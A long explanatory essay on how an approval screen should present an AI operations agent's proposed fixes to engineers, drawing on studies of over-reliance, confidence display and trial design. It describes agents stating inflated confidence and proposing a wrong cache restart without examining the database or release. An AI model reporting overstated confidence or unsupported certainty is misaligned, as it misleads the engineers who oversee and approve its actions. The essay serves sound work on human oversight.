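In the first experiment in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which city a photograph showed, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

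| | Stated 60% | Stated 70% | Stated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Accuracy gained with the AI's help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| People who described the calibration correctly | 29% | not given here | 26% |

With the overconfident AI, people's misuse rate, a measure of how often they followed wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. Most of them thought the AI's confidence was about right. They got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to notice the problem. An engineer who sees whether fixes work would have a better chance. But the AI overstated its accuracy by only 10 points, compared with 15 in the example of the 60 proposals.

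In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on their practice answers. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their overall results didn't improve significantly. A note such as "This agent tends to be overconfident" leaves the approver to guess how much to subtract. It would be better for a program to correct the confidence figure before anyone sees it.

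### A number, a word, a range or a track record

A proposal can express the same confidence in several ways. The examples use the agent that gave 60 proposals a confidence of 95% and was right on 48 of them.

| Form | On the proposal | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "95% likely to be right" | The approver can compare it with a threshold | Looks precise even if the agent made it up |
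| Word | "Sure" | Quick to read | Could mean 85% or 99% |
| Range | "Between 68% and 88% likely to be right" | Shows how limited the data are | Awkward if the threshold falls inside it |
| Track record | "48 of the last 60 proposals marked 95% were right" | Reveals overconfidence | Needs reliable records of past outcomes |

None of these experiments compared all four. A word can shift people's estimates in the right direction, as Steyvers and colleagues found, but it may not distinguish 85% from 99%. With costs at ten to one, an approver would refuse a fix at 85% and approve it at 99%. A team could define "sure" as anything above its threshold, but the word's meaning would then change whenever the costs changed.

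Choosing between a single value and a range may not matter much. In a second experiment with 600 people, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues compared the two, each in two styles of chart, and found no meaningful difference in accuracy, although they had expected the ranges to work better.

The track record is the most useful form for approving fixes because it shows what happened, not the agent's opinion of itself. The "N times out of 10" in the census experiment only restated the AI's probability in a form that looked like a track record. The record has to cover proposals like the current one, because an overall success rate can't help an approver tell a good proposal from a bad one. People may not make much use of an overall rate either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing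 its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations didn't help.

Counting only similar incidents leaves a smaller sample. If 16 of 20 similar proposals were correct, the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. To be reasonably confident that an agent exceeds the ten-to-one threshold, a team would need to see about 32 correct proposals in a row. Few teams have 32 comparable cache incidents, and an update to the agent's model may make the old ones irrelevant.

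The record can also overstate the agent's accuracy. If it includes only approved proposals, it leaves out the bad ones that engineers caught. A program, not the agent, should select the similar incidents by a fixed rule. People should judge whether each past proposal was right, including a sample of those that engineers rejected.

### When to leave confidence off

The approval screen should not show a confidence percentage that the agent simply states about its own proposal. For the cache restart, "95% confident" would be based on the same memory graphs as the diagnosis, so it would add no evidence. But it would exceed the ten-to-one threshold, so an engineer who followed the rule correctly would approve a wrong proposal.

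The team can add a confidence figure once it has enough outcomes to show how often proposals with a given score are right, and that higher-scoring proposals are right more often. The figure should be the probability that the whole proposal is right. If the team can estimate only whether the diagnosis is right, it should make that clear in the label: "Similar diagnoses were right in 48 of 60 incidents. This doesn't cover whether the restart will work." The team should remove the figure after the agent's model changes, or for a kind of incident that the record doesn't cover, until it has new outcomes.

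A confidence score that isn't reliable enough to show the engineer may still help decide when a proposal is ready for review. If past proposals with low scores were usually wrong, a program could have the agent gather more evidence before involving the engineer. This would need testing too, since the agent might return with the same diagnosis and a higher score.

People also infer confidence from the agent's wording and from how much it writes, so a proposed fix can still seem certain without a percentage. If the designer leaves out "95%" but keeps "This is clearly a memory leak", the engineer still gets an unsupported claim of certainty. The software should also remove such phrases.

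Instead of a percentage, the proposal can state facts that give the approver a reason to doubt it. Senja and colleagues' agent, for example, reports whether each investigation ended because the agent had gathered the required evidence, used up its allowance of queries, or lost access to its tools. "The agent ran out of queries before it examined the database" would give the engineer at 14:12 a specific reason to hold off on the restart and a place to look next.

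## Arranging the proposal on the screen

An engineer may spend half a minute on a proposal during an outage, but the change, its blast radius, the evidence and the predictions would fill several screens. So the designer has to choose what the engineer sees first, what goes behind a link, and whether anything should appear before the agent's answer.

### Four displays for the same requests

Hossain and colleagues ran the experiment closest to an engineer approving a fix. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked them to approve or deny actions that an AI agent proposed involving email, calendars, shared documents and purchases. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the actions would have broken a restriction that the agent's user had set at the start.

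For example, a user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The displays differed in what they put around such a request:

- **Short description:** a brief account of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the description, plus the exact tool, file and recipient.
- **Log:** all of this, plus the user's restriction and a record of the agent's earlier steps in time order.
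- **Consequence:** the same facts as the log, rearranged. The restriction comes first, in the user's own words. Below it, the file's history stands beside the exact action. Directly above the buttons, a statement joins the two: the file comes from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor.

The statement doesn't call this a violation. The reader has to compare it with the restriction, and can open the recorded events behind it.

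| | Short description | Exact arguments | Log | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Right actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Readiness to approve, c | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
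| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from the pooled approval rates, and Hossain and colleagues don't report them. The rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 is uncertain, because its standard error is about 0.28 even if every decision is treated as independent. The fall in readiness to approve is clearer. If only readiness had changed, approvals of wrong actions would have fallen to about 33% and approvals of right ones to about 79%. Both actual rates were better than that, so people probably got better at telling right actions from wrong ones, but much of the improvement came from greater caution.

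Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on the mix of proposals and the harm each mistake does. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 800 of them right, and a wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If a wrong rejection counts as one unit of harm, the rates in the table give a total of about 1,167 units for the short description and about 597 for the consequence display, compared with 800 for refusing everything. An approval step with only a short description would then be worse than having no agent. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if only a fifth of proposals were wrong. Hossain and colleagues doubt this, because people who rarely see a bad request get used to approving.

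Most of the fall in wrong approvals came from adding information. Only the comparison between the log and the consequence display isolates the effect of arrangement, because the two contain the same facts. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes no effect. They hadn't preregistered the analysis, and only 20 people saw each display. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the consequence display.

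The participants weren't engineers approving fixes, and their task was easier in that the log and the consequence display each showed everything needed for the right answer, all of it true. The engineer at 14:12 has to judge a diagnosis that may be false. The experiment therefore supports showing the consequences of a change, but it provides little evidence about how well people catch a wrong diagnosis or what they do when the consequence statement itself is mistaken.

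The consequence display didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved seven of 30 such actions with either display. Restarting the cache causes harm through such a chain. The restart empties a node, the node's reads go to the database, the database passes its limit, and search slows down. The proposal should give the whole chain, because "Search may slow down" would leave out the steps that an engineer could check.

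### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

All four displays showed the agent's request immediately. In the dermatology study, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own diagnosis, so a designer might want engineers to form an opinion first. Researchers call techniques that make people do this "cognitive forcing functions". According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

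In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these devices on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a swap and was right 75% of the time. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation at once.

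When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using one of the three devices followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for the comparison groups. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the comparison groups and 49% for people who judged the same meals without any AI. The three devices didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a short wait.

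Over all the meals, the devices made almost no difference to how often people found the right ingredient (57% against 56%). Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt a little when it was right. Calculated from the averages, the rate at which people followed right suggestions was about 67% with the devices and 72% without. If an agent made 1,000 proposals and 800 were right, the same changes would lead people to reject about 40 more right proposals and approve 32 fewer wrong ones. That would reduce total harm if approving a wrong proposal does more than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

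Users seem to dislike these devices less than later papers suggest. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that users gave the lowest ratings to the devices that worked best. In the original study's figures, people found the systems with these devices more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the systems and willingness to use them frequently did not differ significantly. People who liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose a format by asking users which they prefer.

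Experts may react differently. Le, Miller and colleagues review two studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice tended to make less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave the advice more weight. After making their own estimates, they moved about halfway towards the AI's on average, and time pressure appeared to pull them further. Making an initial judgment therefore may not do much to stop an engineer from deferring to the agent under time pressure, such as when checkout is down.

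A 30-second wait is hard to justify in an outage, but the engineer has to wait for the agent to investigate anyway. Google's agents take about two minutes after an alert fires. While the agent investigates at 14:10, the engineer's screen could show the fixed charts for a checkout alert and the question "Where do you think the fault is?" The engineer would see that the database slowed down a minute after the 14:02 release, and might well choose the release. If the agent then named the cache as the cause, the disagreement would be a reason to look again.

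Nobody appears to have tested this with engineers. Someone woken at night may spend those two minutes finding a laptop, so the question should be optional, and the proposal shouldn't wait for an answer.

### Evidence for more than one cause

An engineer who has no idea what else could be wrong can't make a useful first guess. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that software should often give no recommendation. Instead, the person picks a possible answer and the software presents the evidence for and against it, an approach Miller calls evaluative AI. In his sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor can open any of them. For one kind of cancer, the lesion's location and scarring count in favour, and its asymmetry and itchiness count against.

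The aim is to stop people from fixing on one answer and looking only for evidence that supports it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the approach on 302 people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, and the software was wrong about half of them. One group saw the software's answer with the evidence for it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without the answer. The d′ and c values here are also calculated from the average rates.

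| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Readiness to agree, c | −0.78 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence on every option reduced their agreement with wrong answers by about 21 points and with right ones by less than 7, without taking more time. The worst design hid the answer but kept the evidence for it. People couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support, so they often ignored it.

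The software scored each piece of evidence by its weight. For a fact x and a possible cause h,

weight = log [ probability of x if h is true / probability of x if h is false ]

A positive weight supports the cause and a negative one counts against it. With the invented probabilities used earlier for the cache incident, the weights for a leak are about +0.4 for high memory use and −3.7 for the sudden slowdown of the database (using natural logarithms). An engineer seeing the two numbers side by side would know which fact to look at. But Le and colleagues could estimate their probabilities from about 1,500 house sales, and few teams have records of that many similar incidents.

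Balanced evidence can also mislead. One house had sold for a high price, but all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence on all three ranges chose medium. An agent that never looked at the release could mislead an approver in the same way by listing four memory graphs under "cache leak" and nothing under "14:02 release". A program should therefore fill in the same measurements for every cause and mark any missing ones "not examined".

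In their word-puzzle experiment, Benk and Miller tested one design that showed evidence without a recommendation and another that let people explore alternatives to a recommendation. Neither produced a significantly better d′ than the ordinary designs.

A list of possible causes can also narrow the engineer's thinking. When Miller's sketch reduces seven diagnoses to three, a doctor may stop considering the other four, one of which could be right. In the radiology experiment, people who saw a ranked list followed wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a single answer. If the agent listed a cache leak, a full disk and a network fault, the engineer might think the alternatives had been considered, even though the list omits the release.

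Miller recommends his approach for decisions that are rare and important, and where people have time to explore. An outage usually meets only the first two conditions. He also warns that it may take more mental effort, and that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too. (When he described both kinds of adviser to an audience of over 100, only three people preferred the one that gives an answer and defends it. But people may prefer one adviser on hearing a description and use another at 3 a.m.)

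For most proposals, the fixed charts are a reasonable compromise because they give the engineer evidence about several possible causes without ranking them. The screen could link to a fuller comparison for changes that might do enough harm to justify a few more minutes of review.

### Explanations take attention from the plan

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded where people looked on a screen that showed both a plan and suggested changes to it. The participants were 12 current or assistant ward managers and four nurses. Each accepted or declined six suggested changes to a month's shifts, once with an explanation of a few words beside each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without explanations.

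When the screen showed explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted about the same number of suggestions with explanations (4.50) as without (4.44), and felt about equally confident in both cases.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. That is a benefit only if the explanations contained what the managers would otherwise have looked up, and the managers may simply have checked less. The study can't show which happened, because it didn't score whether accepting each suggestion was the right decision. With 16 participants, it also couldn't have detected a small change in acceptance. But even a few words of explanation drew people's eyes away from the plan they were about to change. On an approval screen,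 a short explanation could similarly draw an engineer's eyes away from the charts.

The study also gives a reason to write predictions as plain numbers. In another part, participants saw forecasts with shaded bands for uncertainty and often misidentified the days when the forecast was most or least certain. An engineer can compare the numbers in "2,583 reads a second, limit 4,000" more quickly than they can interpret a shaded chart, and with less chance of a mistake.

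Details that don't fit on the first screen can go on further screens that the approver opens as needed. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for reviewing AI changes that span many code files, developed in workshops with 17 practitioners. The reviewer starts with an overview, opens a file that looks risky, and then examines individual lines. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the design to reduce their overall effort. Respondents had watched an animated demonstration but hadn't used the design to review anything, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops. The survey therefore shows that practitioners like the idea, but it didn't test whether the design helps them catch more mistakes.

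Layers also carry the risk that the approver won't open them. Readers in the citation study checked only about one answer in ten, even though they could see the sources by moving the mouse. Anything that could change the decision should therefore be on the first screen.

### The review bundle

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that run networks and IT systems. It argues that a person should review a structured bundle that the team can score, archive and replay, instead of a chat transcript. A designer can check a draft screen against the bundle's six parts. The table shows these parts for a gentler version of the cache restart, which restarts one node at a time and gives each 20 minutes to refill.

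| Part | What it contains | For the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Change | The exact difference or plan of action | Restart 12 live cache nodes, one at a time, 20 minutes apart |
| Preconditions | What must be true before the change starts | All 12 nodes are running |
| Checks | Tests that the change has to pass | The command is valid, and the database can take the load |
| Canary | How the change will spread from a small trial | Restart one node, let it refill, compare it with the other 11 |
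| Rollback | What triggers a retreat, and the steps | Stop if the database load passes a limit; the cache refills by itself |
| Evidence pointers | Links to the agent's queries and their results | Memory graphs for all 12 nodes |

The bundle is a good way to prevent omissions. A team can also have software reject any proposal with an empty part, so the engineer doesn't have to notice that, for example, the rollback plan is missing. Bilal and colleagues present the bundle as a template and caution that it doesn't guarantee good approvals.

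The restart shows why, because the proposal is wrong even though all six parts are complete and accurate. The checks test whether the change is safe to carry out, but nothing tests whether the cache is slowing checkout. If the screen showed the bundle as six green ticks, an engineer could easily take them as support for the diagnosis, as people seem to have done with the ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned trace. The bundle also has no place to list what the agent didn't examine or to say plainly what the change would do to the shop.

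### The complete proposal

A program that enforces the database's limit blocks the agent's original three-node restart. If the agent then proposes restarting only one node, the proposal passes the check and reaches the engineer at 14:13. This is a harder test of the format because the change is now fairly safe and only the diagnosis is wrong.

| Part of the screen | What the engineer sees | Who fills it in |
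|---|---|---|
| Problem | Checkout takes 4 seconds, normally under 1. Slow since 14:10. | Program, from telemetry |
| Charts | Database: slow since 14:03. Cache: normal speed. Last release: checkout, 14:02. | Program, from the fixed set for this alert |
| Diagnosis | "A memory leak in the cache is slowing checkout." **Not examined:** database response times, 14:02 release. | Agent writes the sentence; program adds the gaps |
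| Change | Restart the live cache: 12 nodes, one at a time, 20 minutes apart. `restart-nodes --group cache-live --batch 1 --wait 20m` | Program, from the command |
| Stopping | You can stop after any node. Lost entries refill in about 20 minutes. Stops automatically if the database gets over 3,500 reads a second for 30 seconds, or if the first node is no faster than the others after refilling. | Program, from limits the team has set |
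| Consequence | Each restart empties one node and sends its reads to the database: 2,583 a second in total, limit 4,000 (calculated 14:13). Product pages and search, now working, also use this cache. The restart takes four hours. It can speed up checkout only if the cache is slow. All 12 nodes are at normal speed. | Program |
| Buttons | **Reject and examine the gaps** / **Approve this command** | |

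The problem and the charts come first because they have been on the screen since 14:10, which gives the engineer a chance to form an opinion before the agent's answer appears below. The charts also let the engineer see the state of the database while reading about the cache.

The diagnosis is one sentence long because the engineer needs to know what the agent believes but doesn't need to read an argument for it. What the agent didn't check follows on the same line, so that anyone who reads the diagnosis also sees its gaps. These gaps are also the strongest reason on the screen to refuse the fix, because the database slowed a minute after a release and the agent checked neither the database nor the release.

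The screen shows the diagnosis, then the proposed change, then the consequence of that change, because the engineer has to connect the diagnosis to the consequence. A plain-language description of the change comes before the command because it is quicker to read, and the command follows for anyone who wants to check it. The approve button applies only to that command, so if the command is edited later, it needs a new approval.

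The consequence appears directly above the buttons, as it did in Hossain and colleagues' display, so the stopping line comes before it. The consequence explains the chain from the restart to the database in steps because a single compressed statement didn't help their participants with longer chains. Its last two sentences give the condition for success and the current measurement, and the engineer draws the conclusion. A team could have the program block the restart instead, but an engineer might know that the cache is slow for a few important requests, which an average can hide.

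The reject button starts the next step because checkout is still broken after an engineer rejects a restart. If rejecting led only to a blank screen, an engineer under pressure would have a reason to approve a doubtful fix. No experiment described here tested a reject button that starts the next step.

The same layout also has to help the engineer recognize a correct proposal. Suppose the engineer rejects the restart, and three minutes later the agent proposes rolling back the release. The charts still show the database slowing just after 14:02, which fits the new diagnosis. The consequence line gives the agent's prediction that the first checkout server to be rolled back will become faster than the other nine, and lists the other changes that the rollback would remove. The gaps might now include the cache's memory. An engineer who rejected every proposal with a gap would reject this one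 too, so the program should list only the gaps that the team has marked as important for that kind of alert.

This example makes the format look better than it is, because the fixed charts happen to cover the part of the system that failed. If an outside payment company had caused the slowdown, the engineer might see normal lines for the database and the cache, a plausible diagnosis and no listed gaps. The consequence line would still give the engineer a reason to refuse the restart, but nothing on the screen would indicate the real fault.

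### What stays off the first screen

The middle column has roughly 150 words of text, which most people could read in well under a minute. An engineer is unlikely to read much more than that during an outage, so each addition makes them more likely to skip something else.

The agent's step-by-step case for a leak, its full list of queries, and the list of programs connected to the cache go behind a link. But if a program finds a connection that the dependency map doesn't contain, the consequence line should mention that connection. Checks that the proposal has passed also go behind a link, because a proposal must pass them before it reaches the engineer.

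The screen shows no confidence percentage because the agent in this example has no record of similar proposals to base one on. It also omits an overall risk score because an engineer could take "low risk" as a reason to try the restart and see whether it works.

The screen also omits the three-node version that the program blocked. That version would have overloaded the database, which suggests the agent probably hadn't looked at the database, but the engineer can see this directly in the list of gaps, along with where to look next.

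## Testing a proposal format before relying on it

The finished screen for the cache restart combines some ideas that nobody has tested with others that researchers tested separately, mostly on people who weren't engineers. A team can find out how its own engineers would use the screen by replaying past incidents with an approve button that does nothing. Many teams already rehearse outages. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes Google's "Wheel of Misfortune", in which staff role-play incidents based on real ones. To turn this kind of exercise into a trial of proposal formats, a team adds known answers, random assignment and a record of every decision.

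### Collecting incidents to replay

The team needs past incidents with known causes and telemetry it still has. Datadog, a monitoring software vendor, tests the operations agent it sells by replaying incidents. According to a summary by ZenML, some investigations could no longer be replayed because the telemetry had expired. A team should therefore save the telemetry soon after each incident, including data from services that turned out to be healthy, because engineers in the trial will want to check those too.

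A saved copy also makes the comparison fairer than recreating the fault for each engineer. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the same fault can differ in severity, duration and reach each time someone triggers it. They saved the state of a test system during 754 faults, so everyone who asks the same diagnostic question about a fault gets the same answer.

Saved telemetry can't show what would have happened under a different fix. *SREGym* (2026), which describes a set of live failure tests for operations agents, makes this point about fixed collections of incident data. To confirm that a proposed fix is wrong, the team can recreate the fault in a test system and try the fix there. Otherwise, two engineers who know the service and aren't in the trial can judge the fix independently, and the team can drop any proposal the two disagree about.

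### Three kinds of wrong proposal

For each incident, the team prepares a right proposal and at least one plausible wrong one. Each engineer should see only one proposal per incident, because comparing two would give away the answer. The wrong proposals should cover three kinds of mistake:

| Kind of mistake | Example from the cache incident | Part of the screen that should expose it |
|---|---|---|
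| Wrong cause | Restart the cache, one node at a time | Charts and unexamined evidence |
| Right cause, harmful fix | Blame the release, but restart the database to clear its slow queries | Consequence |
| Excessive scope | Roll back the checkout release and every other release that day | Exact change and its blast radius |

A single overall rate of wrong approvals can hide a format's weakness. If a test used equal numbers of each kind of flawed proposal and the overall rate fell from 40% to 30%, the whole improvement could come from proposals with excessive scope, where the rate might have fallen from 40% to 10%. Engineers would still approve as many proposals with wrong diagnoses as before.

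The kind and size of a mistake seem to affect whether reviewers catch it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 51% of one kind of error and 40% of another, and 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They changed only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. A trial should therefore record whether engineers refuse a proposal, since noticing a problem may not lead them to do so.

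*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers a model for the third row of the table. Each participant's task involved 11 actions the agent needed to take and seven that went too far.

The best wrong proposals to test with are real mistakes by the team's own agent. If the team has to invent some, it should match them to the correct proposals in length, tone and completeness. Otherwise, engineers may learn to reject any proposal with gaps in its evidence, even though real agents leave gaps in correct proposals too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting all the evidence for it in about 30% of cases.

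Some proposals should also contain a mistake in the part of the screen that a program writes, such as an outdated database limit. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of this kind.

### Running the trial

The team assigns engineers to formats at random, balancing the groups for experience, and leaves out anyone who worked on the original incidents. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes to complete two practice requests and 12 decisions. An operations trial could use the same numbers, with six right proposals and two wrong ones of each kind. Across the trial, each incident should appear equally often with each format, and as often with a right proposal as with a wrong one.

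For each proposal, the software records whether the engineer approved it, how long the decision took and which links the engineer opened. After committing to an answer, the engineer states their confidence and gives a one-line reason. The reason helps distinguish an engineer who refused the restart because the database had slowed down from one who refuses every restart. But people who expect to justify each decision may look more closely than usual, so the team could wait until the end to ask for reasons. Engineers who reject a proposal should also say where they would look next, since the outage would still be ongoing.

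Before the test, the team should decide which result matters most and when it will exclude a participant's data. It should also keep the agent's proposals identical across formats, except for the parts it is testing.

### How many engineers a trial needs

Suppose engineers approve 40% of wrong proposals with the current format, and the team wants to detect a fall to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If every decision were independent, the number of wrong proposals needed for each format would be:

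n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.25, and the values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and 80% power. The answer is about 150.

Decisions by the same engineer aren't independent, because some people approve more readily than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). If each engineer judges m wrong proposals, the team must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With six wrong proposals each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so each format needs about 224 wrong proposals, or 38 engineers, and two formats need 76 engineers. At 20 minutes each, that is only about 25 hours of work, so the main difficulty is finding enough people.

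The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, which a small pilot would help to check. With a correlation of 0.3, each format would need 63 engineers. If the correlation is 0.1, doubling the wrong proposals to 12 per engineer reduces the number of engineers per format only from 38 to 27. These numbers are minimums because the calculation leaves out differences between incidents.

Hossain and colleagues had 120 wrong requests per display, about half the number this calculation requires, which helps explain why their comparison of the two fullest displays was inconclusive. Even the full trial would give only rough results for each kind of mistake. With 76 wrong proposals of one kind per format, a 25% approval rate would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

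### What a smaller team can do

A smaller team can have each engineer use both formats, so that each person's general tendency to approve affects the results for both. With six wrong proposals per format, the trial would need about 23 engineers in total instead of 76, although each would judge twice as many proposals. This assumes that changing the format affects everyone about equally.

Medical researchers often use a similar design. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read half of their prostate scans with AI and half without, then swapped after four weeks and read the same scans again. Engineers would probably remember an outage and its cause, so they should get different incidents in the second half of the test. One group would see the first set of incidents with format A and the second set with format B, and the other group would see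 the first set with format B and the second with format A.

The order of the formats can still affect the result. An engineer who learned from the fuller screen to check the database may keep doing so with the simpler one, which would make the formats look more alike than they are. So the trial can't show how people would behave if they used only one format.

Testing more incidents can't fully make up for testing with few engineers. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) give an example comparing two kinds of scan. Six radiologists, or readers, would need 170 cases to detect the chosen difference and five would need 213, but with three, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers, preferably more, to draw conclusions about other readers. With fewer, researchers should apply their results only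 to the people they tested.

That restriction matters less to a team of six that tests everyone on its rota, because those are the people who will use the format, though the result wouldn't cover a new colleague or another team. If each of the six judged six wrong proposals per format, the trial could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall in wrong approvals from 40% to about 13%. It could easily miss a smaller difference, so finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the formats work equally well. The trial could still expose a specific fault. If four of the six approve the same harmful change because they misread the same line, the team should rewrite that line.

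### Analysing the results

Suppose 38 engineers test each format, with the approval rates shown in this table. The harm figures are per 1,000 proposals and count a wrong approval as ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

| | Current format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approval rate | 40% | 25% |
| Right approval rate | 90% | 85% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.53 | 1.71 |
| Readiness to approve, c | −0.51 | −0.18 |
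| Cost if half the proposals are wrong, as in the trial | 2,050 | 1,325 |
| Cost if 20% are wrong | 880 | 620 |
| Cost if 2% are wrong | 178 | 197 |

The new format made engineers more cautious. It may also have helped them tell right proposals from wrong ones. Their d′, which measures this ability, rose by 0.18, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 even if all the decisions are independent, so the rise could be chance. A trial large enough to detect a drop in wrong approvals may be too small to detect an improvement in d′.

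At these rates and costs, the new format does less harm than the current one only if more than about 3% of proposals are wrong. To apply this threshold, the team needs to know what share of the proposals that reach approvers are wrong, not the agent's overall error rate.

The team should also report the uncertainty in the rate of right approvals. Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence display reduced right approvals by 1.7 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5, so they couldn't claim that the display had little effect on right approvals.

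To estimate these effects while allowing for differences between people and incidents, the team can fit a mixed model:

z(chance of approval) = a + b × F + R × (d + e × F) + engineer + incident

F is 1 for the new format and 0 for the current one, and R is 1 for a right proposal and 0 for a wrong one. The coefficient b is the effect of the new format on approval of wrong proposals, d is the discrimination with the current format, and e is the change in discrimination with the new one. The last two terms account for differences in how readily engineers approve proposals and how convincing the proposals are for each incident. Without the incident term, the model would treat one unusually convincing wrong proposal that 30 engineers approve as 30 separate pieces of evidence against a format. If each engineer uses both formats, the model should also let the effect of the format vary between engineers.

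### How a trial can mislead

A long series of decisions might itself produce over-reliance. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation with an AI's help. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, each with one wrong AI answer, to track over-reliance through the series. In three of the four groups, over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in their model, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. For people who did everything in one sitting without explanations, the trend in time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

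Boredom would explain this, but so would growing trust in the AI, which could also happen at work. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues had some participants do one block at a time, at least an hour apart. This made no clear difference, perhaps because people found ten sessions annoying. The cause is still unknown, but a team can see whether wrong approvals rise from block to block if it divides its own test the same way, with the same number of wrong proposals in each block, in random order.

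Wrong proposals are also much more common in a trial than they should be at work, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) report that students missed an average of 51.1% of cancerous blood cells when 10% of the images showed them. In a field experiment, 290 people labelled images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, and got feedback on a separate set. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms. These people weren't judging AI advice, but engineers who rarely see a wrong proposal may similarly let more through. Because feedback can change how many errors people catch, any feedback in the trial should be the same for every format.

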